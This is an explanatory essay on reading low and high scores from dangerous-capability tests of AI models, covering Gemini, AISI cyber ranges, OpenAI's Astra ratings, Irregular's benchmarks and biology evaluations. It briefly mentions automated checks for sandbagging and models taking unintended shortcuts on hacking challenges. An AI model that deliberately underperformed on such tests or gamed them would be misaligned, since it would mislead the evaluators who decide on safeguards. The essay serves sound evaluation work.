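The evaluator still has to know which step to test. According to Duvenaud, his colleague Holden Karnofsky thinks the hard part of a large attack is not striking too early, while another colleague, Evan Hubinger, emphasises subterfuge and predicting what will look suspicious. A test of technical skill alone would not measure any of these abilities.

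### Who is using the model?

A model can bring one person close to causing harm and leave another far from it, so the threshold does not have the single position on the scale assumed so far. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this with gates and ladders.

An actor's distance from causing a particular harm is whatever they still lack to make it feasible, such as expertise, money, equipment or materials. That distance depends on how hard the harm is to cause, not how bad it would be, and on what the actor already has. AI can supply some of what is missing. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so an ordinary person remains a long way from a nuclear weapon, but a state with its own nuclear industry may be missing mostly the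 kind of knowledge that a model can provide.

A rule-out test set at the right level for one actor may be too hard to rule out danger from another. Suppose a test requires a model to guide a beginner through a whole laboratory procedure. A model that fails may not be dangerous in a beginner's hands, and one trial with novices found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025. But an expert might need help with only one step, and the model might be able to give it.

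Some actors can also make use of a low success rate. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. A score of about 5% would look like failure on most tests, but it was a success for a laboratory that could make 300 attempts. Similarly, GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11% on Irregular's long scenarios but solved 5 of the 11 at least once, which may matter more than the average to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

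### What does a score of zero rule out?

A model that fails every task might seem to leave less room for argument, but a short run of failures rules out surprisingly little. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of failing n independent tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to find the highest rate that is still compatible with no successes. At 95% confidence, it is:

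upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failures in ten tasks, the bound is 26%. A model that solves a quarter of such tasks on average would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. The bound falls to 14% after 20 failures with no successes, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. Carter and Woolson were writing about small drug trials, where the "success" is a harmful side effect, and they warn against calling a treatment harmless just because none of a few patients had one.

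A bound is low enough only if it is below the score that a model at the threshold would get. On the invented test of difficulty 5, that score is 12%, so the 26% bound from ten failures doesn't rule out that the tested model is at the threshold. The same ten failures would easily rule it out on a test where a model at the threshold scores 50%.

Very rare successes are even harder to rule out. Kaur considers using a 520-prompt safety test to tell whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If none of the 520 prompts produces harmful output, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence against it. Such rare failures matter if attackers can try thousands of times. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied similar statistics to published evaluations and found that several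 widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little statistical power for the accompanying policy claims.

The formula assumes independent trials with the same chance of success, and repeated attempts at a single task come fairly close to that. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking 16 attempts at each of 15 attacks on simulated networks, and counted an attack as passed if one attempt succeeded. A fail means 0 successes in 16 attempts, which puts the upper bound on the model's success rate for that attack at 17%. The model failed four attacks, including one called Leaked Token. An older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had passed Leaked Token, while GPT-5.3-Codex failed it despite doing better than the older model overall. So even 16 failures don't show that a task is beyond models of that general ability.

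Ten different tasks an evaluator picked by hand are further from what the formula assumes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do (2024)* explains that a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard set can be expected to do about as well on other questions from that set. But real attacks don't come from the set, and there is no complete list of them from which an evaluator could draw a random sample.

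The choice of tasks can also be biased. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on. Choosing tasks because earlier models failed them has a similar effect, even if everyone is honest. And if the ten tasks share an obstacle, the failures may count as only one, for which the upper bound is 95%.

Attackers look for the easiest target rather than choosing at random, and if an attack fails they can try another. The 26% is at best an upper limit on the model's average success across a pool of similar tasks, but an attacker needs only one task, in that pool or outside it, that the model can do.

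### The opposite mistake

Saturating an easy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, though some people make the reverse error of treating it as proof. Models on both sides of the threshold will pass such a test. Suppose a test has 20 tasks of difficulty −3. A model at the threshold gets a perfect score 95% of the time, and the invented model of ability 2, one point below the threshold, gets one 87% of the time. Even a model of ability 0 gets a perfect score more than a third of the time.

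Impressive skills can be misleading in the same way. CSIS defines a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a barrier between an actor and a specific harm. A model could solve every puzzle in a hacking competition without weakening any such barrier, if the attackers in question could already solve such puzzles or if something else was stopping them.

A developer may still have good reason to act before it has proof. OpenAI wasn't certain that GPT-5.4 Thinking had the hacking abilities that define its High level, but the model had reached the early-warning score on each of the three tests. OpenAI could no longer rule High out, so it treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards.

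Such precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards, and planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first. It also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems.

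## What did Google DeepMind conclude from its harder hacking tests?

In November 2025, Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which includes its new model's results on two sets of hacking challenges and the company's interpretation of them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set and none of the 13 in the new one.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a danger level called Cyber Uplift Level 1, but not the level itself. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives an attacker. A model reaches Level 1 if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks so much that the company would expect severe additional harm.

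### The old set

Google based the old set of challenges on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from 20 countries, as Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) explain in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*. It identified seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and denial of service, and looked for the stages at which AI could most reduce an attacker's costs. It then created 50 challenges that cover an attack from gathering intelligence to developing malware. From the first results, Flynn and colleagues judged that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough abilities.

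Each challenge tests one bottleneck task, such as writing a working attack for a known flaw. The 12 hard ones are at the level of an experienced security professional. All are capture-the-flag challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro could type commands, run Python scripts and search the web to solve them. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 12 hard challenges. The Gemini 2.5 models got to 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, but on two of those it found a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Experts read the transcripts and decided the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved them the intended way. Google DeepMind counted both as solved, which was the cautious choice.

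Some of the rise may come from better elicitation. The Gemini 2.0 models had between 10 and 30 attempts at each challenge, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75. A model that solves a challenge once in 100 tries has about a 10% chance of getting credit for it in 10 attempts and a 53% chance in 75. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more attempts (100) than Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps in each attempt and had extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind warns that the scores are not strictly comparable. It preferred to measure the newest model accurately because older models are further from the thresholds. That is sensible for safety, but it makes the trend harder to interpret.

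### The new set

Google DeepMind had expected the old set to become inadequate, so it worked with the same outside partner on harder, more realistic challenges. Each of the 13 new challenges simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to scout the target, break in through a flaw, map the network from inside and then exploit a second flaw. The new set also covers all seven kinds of attack, which the old one did not.

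Gemini 3 Pro didn't complete any of the 13 harder hacking tests. Google DeepMind wrote that preliminary results on the new set "confirm that Gemini 3 Pro is still below the CCL" (Critical Capability Level). A chart caption in the same report repeats the claim without the word "preliminary".

Google DeepMind reported the model's 11 out of 12 on the old set next to its zero on the new one. It left the alert in force, kept its safeguards against misuse for hacking, and did not say that the model had moved away from the danger threshold. It had already judged the Gemini 2.5 models to be below that threshold before it published anything about the new set, so the zero gave it a reason to keep that verdict and didn't overturn a finding of danger. By then, the old set had few challenges left that the model could fail.

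Google DeepMind had other reasons for its conclusion too. To interpret its test results, it had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It divided each attack into seven phases, and one or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Security experts then reviewed the test results before Google DeepMind decided whether the model had reached the threshold. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled more with hard ones, which Google DeepMind considered consistent with its own findings.

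The company's staff and automated tools also checked samples of transcripts for trivial causes of failure, such as broken test environments and faulty tool calls. Automated checks for sandbagging found none.

Bad luck is not a plausible explanation either. Google DeepMind reports 10 to 200 attempts per challenge across its models, and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. If the model also had 75 attempts at each of the 13 new challenges, it failed 975 times in a row. Even with only a 1% chance of success on every attempt, a model would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of failing them all.

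### How much does a zero out of 13 rule out?

Those 975 failures are strong evidence about these 13 challenges but much weaker evidence about other attacks of the same kind, because for those the sample size is only 13. The formula for zero successes in the previous section gives an upper bound of 21% at 95% confidence, so Gemini 3 Pro might still solve up to about a fifth of similar challenges if it had as many attempts at each.

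Even this bound assumes that the challenges are independent and representative, but Google DeepMind and its partner designed them by hand. If results tend to be the same across challenges based on the same kind of attack, the 13 failures amount to only about seven independent ones, and the bound rises to 35%.

Whether 21% is low enough depends on the score at the threshold, and Google DeepMind did not publish an estimate of that score. The table gives the chance of a zero for several possible threshold scores. The last column applies Kaur's rule for weighing a clean result, under the generous assumption that a model below the threshold would always score zero.

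| Share of such challenges that a model at the threshold would solve | Chance that it solves none of 13 | How far a zero lowers the odds that a model is at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | about 8,000 times |
| 20% | 5.5% | about 18 times |
| 10% | 25% | about 4 times |
| 5% | 51% | about 2 times |

The word "confirm" is fair if a model at the threshold would solve half the challenges. If it would solve one in ten, a score of zero is only modest support for the verdict, which then depends mainly on the experts' judgement.

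Google DeepMind also left out the older models' scores on the new set. Those scores would probably have been zero as well, since the older models did worse on easier tasks, but they would still have been useful. Gemini 3 Pro solved five more of the old set's 12 challenges than the Gemini 2.5 models did. If all of them scored zero on the new set, readers could see that it could not detect a large improvement.

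### Helping with an attack without finishing it

Google DeepMind's most important omission is partial progress. It counted only complete attacks, but its threshold concerns the help a model gives attackers, and a model can help a great deal without completing an attack.

Suppose an attack has four stages and each takes a skilled attacker ten days. One model always completes the first three stages and fails the last. Another fails at the first stage. Both score zero, but the first model cuts the attacker's work from 40 days to 10, while the second saves no time.

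Google DeepMind describes the danger in similar terms. Its tests are meant to measure how far a model would lower the cost of a major attack, and it expects the savings to come from "full or partial automation" of the key skills. By that standard, a model could reach the threshold without completing any of the 13 attacks alone, so low scores on the new set can't rule out the danger.

The old set may even be the better guide to the risk from some attackers. Someone with little skill would depend on the model to link the stages together, so the score of zero is reassuring about that kind of attacker. A professional can link the stages without help and may only want the slow parts done faster. The 11 out of 12 would matter more for that attacker, since each of those challenges is a bottleneck task at a professional's level.

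Google DeepMind's experts may have taken this into account. The cost estimates from past attacks are the right tool for doing so, because they would let someone add up the savings in each phase. But the company published neither the estimates nor the calculation, so outsiders can't check how it got from the test results to the verdict. The score of zero is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out attacks like these on its own, but much weaker evidence about how much work the model could save a skilled attacker, which the verdict also depended on.

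### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind hoped to publish more details of the new set. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published three months later, gives no score on either set. According to the card, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and had again reached the alert threshold, but it still did not provide the level of uplift that defines the danger threshold. The card does give scores for automated AI research, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.04.

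Readers therefore can't tell whether the improvement in hacking showed up on the new set. A model that gets one stage further in every simulated attack without completing any would still score zero.

According to the card, Google DeepMind also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power to reason. After adjusting for the extra computing power, the model did considerably worse in this mode, and it showed no sign of greater ability even when given a lot more. So at least this way of using more computing power did not uncover hacking skills that the ordinary tests had missed.

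Google DeepMind's conclusion changed with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in autumn 2026. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that Google was giving it to a group of trusted cyber defenders first and strengthening its safeguards before a wider release. According to Google, the model can find critical flaws, check that they are real and fix them without human help. It had already found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier leading models had missed.

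In the executive summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Google DeepMind says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including Cyber Uplift Level 1. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. The report is far longer than the one on Gemini 3 Pro and has separate parts on hacking threats, elicitation and outside testing.

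The word "approaching" is hard to interpret. It is weaker than "cannot rule out being at the CCL", the label Google DeepMind set out in 2025 for doubtful cases. But in a sense Google's models had been approaching the danger threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert. The new wording presumably means that Argon is closer than Gemini 2.5 Pro was, because the company also reports a significant step up in ability and new safeguards in response. Mowshowitz found the report's table of thresholds confusing and complained that it gave no way to tell what many of the scores meant.

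The 2025 verdict was about Gemini 3 Pro, so a result from Argon, a much more capable model, doesn't show that the verdict was wrong. Overturning it would require evidence about Gemini 3 Pro itself, for example that attackers with better tools could get severe uplift from it. But anyone who took the zero to mean that Google's models were far from the threshold had reason to reconsider within a year.

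### A biology alert that no longer applied

The 2025 report also describes an alert that disappeared for a different reason. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, reached the alert threshold for helping people cause harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the danger threshold, but further analysis persuaded the company that it had not. In November, the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold.

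Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on questions about planning DNA cloning, and about the same on a test of solving problems in virology labs. Google DeepMind had issued version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September, between the two verdicts. The new version puts more emphasis on the additional real-world harm a model could be expected to cause, and less on its abilities in isolation.

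In the garden example, this is like leaving the marks on the wall alone and measuring the latch again. The parent may be right that the first measurement was too low, and Google DeepMind had a serious argument for its change. Someone needs more than correct answers about biology to make a weapon, and Gemini 3 Pro's answers generally lacked the detail that an attacker with few resources would need. The company also kept its safeguards in this area as a precaution.

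Still, the model and the definition changed at the same time, so readers can't tell from the two verdicts what difference each change made. Google DeepMind could have separated the two effects by also judging Gemini 2.5 Deep Think under the new definition, but it published no such verdict.

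## How were low scores on the harder hacking tests of 2026 read, and did they last?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also replaced its hacking tests with harder ones as models passed them. It started in 2023 by questioning chat models, then moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles and later to *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Unlike Google DeepMind, AISI has published how far models got in attacks they didn't finish, which makes a low score much easier to interpret.

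By April 2026 the puzzles were becoming too easy to test the best models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI had also built two simulated networks, called ranges, to test whether models could link dozens of steps together.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

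The Last Ones is a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from first scouting to full control. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

On AISI's test, Opus 4.6 got halfway through an attack on average but never finished one. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, the model would have scored zero, as Gemini 3 Pro did on Google DeepMind's new challenges.

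The averages also hint at how suddenly a zero can end. Mythos Preview's three finished attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps. That is only slightly better than Opus 4.6's average. In most of its attempts, then, Mythos Preview got little further than the older model, yet it finished 30% of the time and Opus 4.6 never did. (Step counts have their own weakness, because the steps aren't equally hard. A model that has completed 16 of 32 may have most of the difficulty still ahead of it, or very little.)

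The other range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, before its industrial skills could matter. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model could attack offices but not factories or power stations. The failure was some evidence that the model couldn't carry out that whole attack alone, but almost none about what it could do for someone who already had access to the industrial controls.

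The result did not last. AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. If the earlier version of Mythos Preview had also had a 30% chance of completing Cooling Tower on each attempt, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing ten in a row, so bad luck is unlikely to explain its failure if AISI gave it that many attempts. As AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out, ability can jump without a new model release. A low score therefore applies only to the version tested, and the developer may already have a more capable one under the same name.

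The scores also depended on the token limit. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens.

AISI was equally careful about the successes. Neither range had active defenders, and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview had shown that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another, so it began building harder ones.

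### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of the hardest of these tests, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in, so a model had to find its own.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate parts, for general business, management and research, with protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for the administrator. AISI told the model to obtain an administrator's credential for the research part and gave it no hints. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.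 According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the reviewers did not find a complete route to the goal.

AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said afterwards: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI tested three OpenAI models:

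| | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and that model's typical run took about three times as long.

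GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which gives a rate of at least 76% at the same confidence level. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, and if it also had 12, its rate is at most 22%. No model in between seems to have solved the range some of the time, which could have given a warning. Scores on long, all-or-nothing tasks can jump like this because small gains in reliability at each step multiply over many steps.

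AISI never had to interpret a period in which every model failed the range. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This was partly an accident of timing. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. If AISI had finished the range in July and tested the OpenAI model then available, it would have seen only failures, and its forecast would have looked sound until OpenAI released a model about two months later that solved the range every time.

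AISI kept raising its forecasts of progress during 2026, and the models still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. It misjudged how long a hard test would stay hard, though it had not claimed that models would be harmless until they could complete the range. Anyone who relies on a low score also has to predict how long the test will stay hard.

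### What the Zero Energy results measure

A wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they could reach internal systems from the beginning. Diario TI reports that AISI's review of the range had missed the error.

The range was easier than a well-run company network in other ways too. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

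OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also disabled. This was the right choice for measuring ability, since a danger threshold describes what a model can do before safeguards are added. But an ordinary customer who asked the public version to attack a network would face refusals and monitoring that were absent from the test.

The Astra models had a head start and no opposition, so their successes are weaker evidence about attacks on a real, well-defended company. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed every time, which makes its failures stronger evidence about its abilities.

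AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have helped the models. That is fair for an attacker who is already inside a network. But the models were given that access at the start, so the results may overstate how well they would do from outside. Mathur reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting positions separately.

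According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

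Haigh's second point also matters for interpreting failures. Many real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy, so a model can fail the range and still be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy even though OpenAI had already rated it High for hacking, the lower of the company's two danger thresholds. If another company's model fails the range next year, the failure won't show that the model is below High.

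### A score of 39% and a rating of Critical

When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in September, the model scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but only 39.0% on the version the company rebuilt with newer flaws, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI raised Astra's hacking rating to Critical, which it had never assigned to a model before. Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the perfect score was misleading and that Astra was much less dangerous than it had seemed.

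OpenAI avoided misreading the low score partly because it had also run GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions of the test. A model run on both the old and the new test is called a *bridge model* because it lets evaluators compare scores between the two.

| | ExploitBench | Rebuilt version, limit of 300 turns | Rebuilt version, fewer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | not published |

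GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell steeply, so much of Astra's drop must come from the change of test. The rebuilt test separated the two models better than the original, which Astra had saturated.

The size of Astra's lead depends on which GPT-5.6 Sol score one uses. The 5.5% score comes from runs limited to 300 turns, where a turn is one exchange between the model and the test environment. OpenAI calls that score an artefact of the limit, which customers using the model at full effort would not face. At similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

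OpenAI's results list Astra's 39.0% beside the 5.5%, apparently under the same 300-turn limit, so comparing 39.0% with 11.5% mixes two sets of limits. That comparison may understate Astra's lead, since Astra might also have scored higher with more turns. But comparing 39.0% with 5.5% probably overstates the lead, because Astra uses far fewer tokens and the turn limit likely lowered its score less. Under the earlier formula, Astra's lead is large in both cases, at 1.6 points of ability over the 11.5% score and 2.4 over the 5.5% score.

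### Why 100% and 39% are not on the same scale

The two versions of ExploitBench also use different scoring. The original has 41 flaws and gives a model partial credit for getting part of the way to a working attack. OpenAI combines what the model achieved in five attempts at each flaw, so one complete success earns full marks for that flaw. The rebuilt version counts only complete success.

Partial credit may well have inflated GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5%, but it can't have inflated Astra's 100%, which requires full marks on every flaw.

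The five attempts matter for both models. The rebuilt version has 20 flaws, and 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, which isn't a whole number, so OpenAI probably averaged over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance of solving each flaw in every attempt, it would solve a given flaw at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time, and would score at least 92% under the original marking. If it always solved the same flaws and never the others, its best-of-five score would still be 39%, plus any partial credit. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the change in marking alone could account for most of the drop.

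A perfect score may also be impossible on the rebuilt version. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a complete attack under the conditions of the test. If only 15 allow one, the highest possible score is 75%, and Astra's 39.0% is just over half of that.

Some of the drop probably corrected an inflated score. In one task of the original test, Astra failed to build an attack with the flaw it was given, then succeeded with another old flaw it recalled. OpenAI cites this as a sign that contamination may have raised the 100% score. But the published figures don't show how much fresh flaws, marking and harder tasks each contributed to the drop.

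### What the experts added

The other evidence for the Critical rating also included low scores. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges with no partial credit, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown, Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, therefore failed more often than it succeeded on three of the company's hacking tests.

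The expert-led assessments matched the threshold more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, then supervised it only for safety and to check its results. They were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. In most AI-assisted security research, a person points the model at promising places and stops it from following dead ends, so this was a stricter test of what Astra could do alone.

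Astra first broke out of a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this browser build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra had a working attack on the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

A danger threshold based on what a model *can* do doesn't require it to succeed most of the time. If Astra breaks into a hardened browser without help, its failures on other tasks can't show that it lacks the ability. They may show that the ability is unreliable or expensive to use, which matters for estimating the damage.

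OpenAI's ratings of the two models also give a rough idea of the score at the Critical threshold, a figure developers rarely publish. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical and Astra at Critical. If both ratings are right, and models with more of the capability the threshold covers score higher on the rebuilt test, then a model that had only just reached Critical would score somewhere between about 12% and 39%. One test of 20 flaws can't narrow this wide range much, but all of it is below 50%, so anyone waiting for that score would have missed the threshold.

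The rating can be challenged because the route to Critical that these assessments tested requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and they describe only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to infer the "many" from those successes and its other evidence. But the company had little to gain by exaggerating, because the rating delayed its own product and required it to add safeguards.

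A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Zero Energy later tested something close to this. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models, although the setup error weakens that support.

### FrontierCyber and the meaning of "hard"

The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had also built a harder test in response to saturation. *FrontierCyber* explains that models were saturating many established hacking benchmarks, and that those still in use often relied on documented flaws. The new test instead uses real systems such as phones, databases and networks. Irregular plants no flaws in them and doesn't tell models where to look.

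GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, or 15%. Astra solved 86, or 38%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by the difficulty that Irregular had predicted for each challenge:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. This difference could be chance. The three lower tiers contain 219 challenges in total, so if they are similar in size, the model's score on each has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But its score should have dropped clearly from Easy to Hard. If the Hard challenges had been two points harder for the model than the Easy ones, the formula would predict a fall from 14% to about 2%.

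Astra's results don't follow the labels either. It did best on the Easy challenges, but better on Hard than on Medium. If the challenges within each tier are treated as equally difficult, the formula gives a gain over GPT-5.6 Sol of 2.3 points on Easy, 0.9 on Medium and 1.1 on Hard. These gains would be about the same if hacking were one ability and the tiers were steps on one scale.

A likely explanation is that people and models find different things hard. AISI has noticed that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find difficult. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a way to rate a challenge's difficulty from the challenge alone, whether a person or an AI will attempt it. Such a rating is useful because it doesn't change when a new model appears. But the formula requires the difficulty for the model being tested, and FrontierCyber's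 labels predicted that difficulty poorly for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The zeros in the Elite tier may mean that its challenges are far beyond current models, but the tier's name doesn't establish that, because GPT-5.6 Sol's results give no reason to assume that the next tier up is always harder for a model. The tier also has only seven challenges, according to OpenAI, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

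Despite the failures, Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to put real systems at meaningful risk, because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets. It added that it had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser, which seems to conflict with that last finding, but the tests were different. OpenAI let the model use up to 64 helper agents and spend a total of 41 hours on the browser. The browser challenge that Irregular describes had an important layer of protection switched off, so Astra's success there was not a complete attack. Astra's failure on Irregular's targets doesn't disprove its success on OpenAI's, but it suggests that Astra could not break into every hardened system.

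### Which low scores lasted?

Scores on Irregular's long attack scenarios rose, as they had on AISI's ranges. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11%. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and Astra 59%, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The comparison with March is approximate because the set had 11 scenarios then, but a difference of one scenario can't explain a fivefold increase.

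Irregular also has a suite of 22 short challenges in three areas, and scores rose in two of them but barely changed in the third. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra averaged 100% on both. On evasion, Sol averaged 51% and Astra 52%.

This is better evidence of a real limit than a first low score on a new test. The two models took the same challenges, there was plenty of room to improve, and Astra was much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at nearly everything else Irregular measured. The evidence is still thin, because evasion is only one part of a 22-challenge suite. It also concerns a skill that AISI's ranges have not tested properly, since none has had a security team to evade.

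## Has the same thing happened with biology tests?

Evaluators have also replaced biology tests with harder ones as models passed them. In August 2024, before any of the hacking cases above, the researcher Luca Righetti described how low scores on harder tests were likely to be misread, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Righetti imagines the chief executive of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach a terrorist to make a biological weapon. The model knows a lot of biology but may only be repeating what anyone could find online, so experts write harder questions. The model passes those too, but does badly when they test whether it can work out why a laboratory procedure has failed. The executive can now "breathe a sigh of relief" and release the model.

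The tests were real, though the executive is invented. Righetti doesn't call the executive's relief a mistake. A model that can't sort out a failed procedure probably won't be much use to a beginner, so this third test works roughly like a rule-out test. The problem arises a year later, when a new model passes it.

### Raising the difficulty step by step

Each time a model passes a test, someone can reasonably object that the test was easier than making a weapon. A model may know facts about viruses but be unable to adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory. It may solve an expert's problem but be unable to teach a beginner, who might not know what to ask or might lack the manual skill to follow the advice. Righetti expects some experts to raise credible objections even if beginners did better with AI in a real laboratory.

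So developers keep making the tests harder. They treat low scores as evidence of safety without ever quite accepting high scores as evidence of danger, and nobody has agreed in advance which result would justify a costly step such as pausing development. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on.

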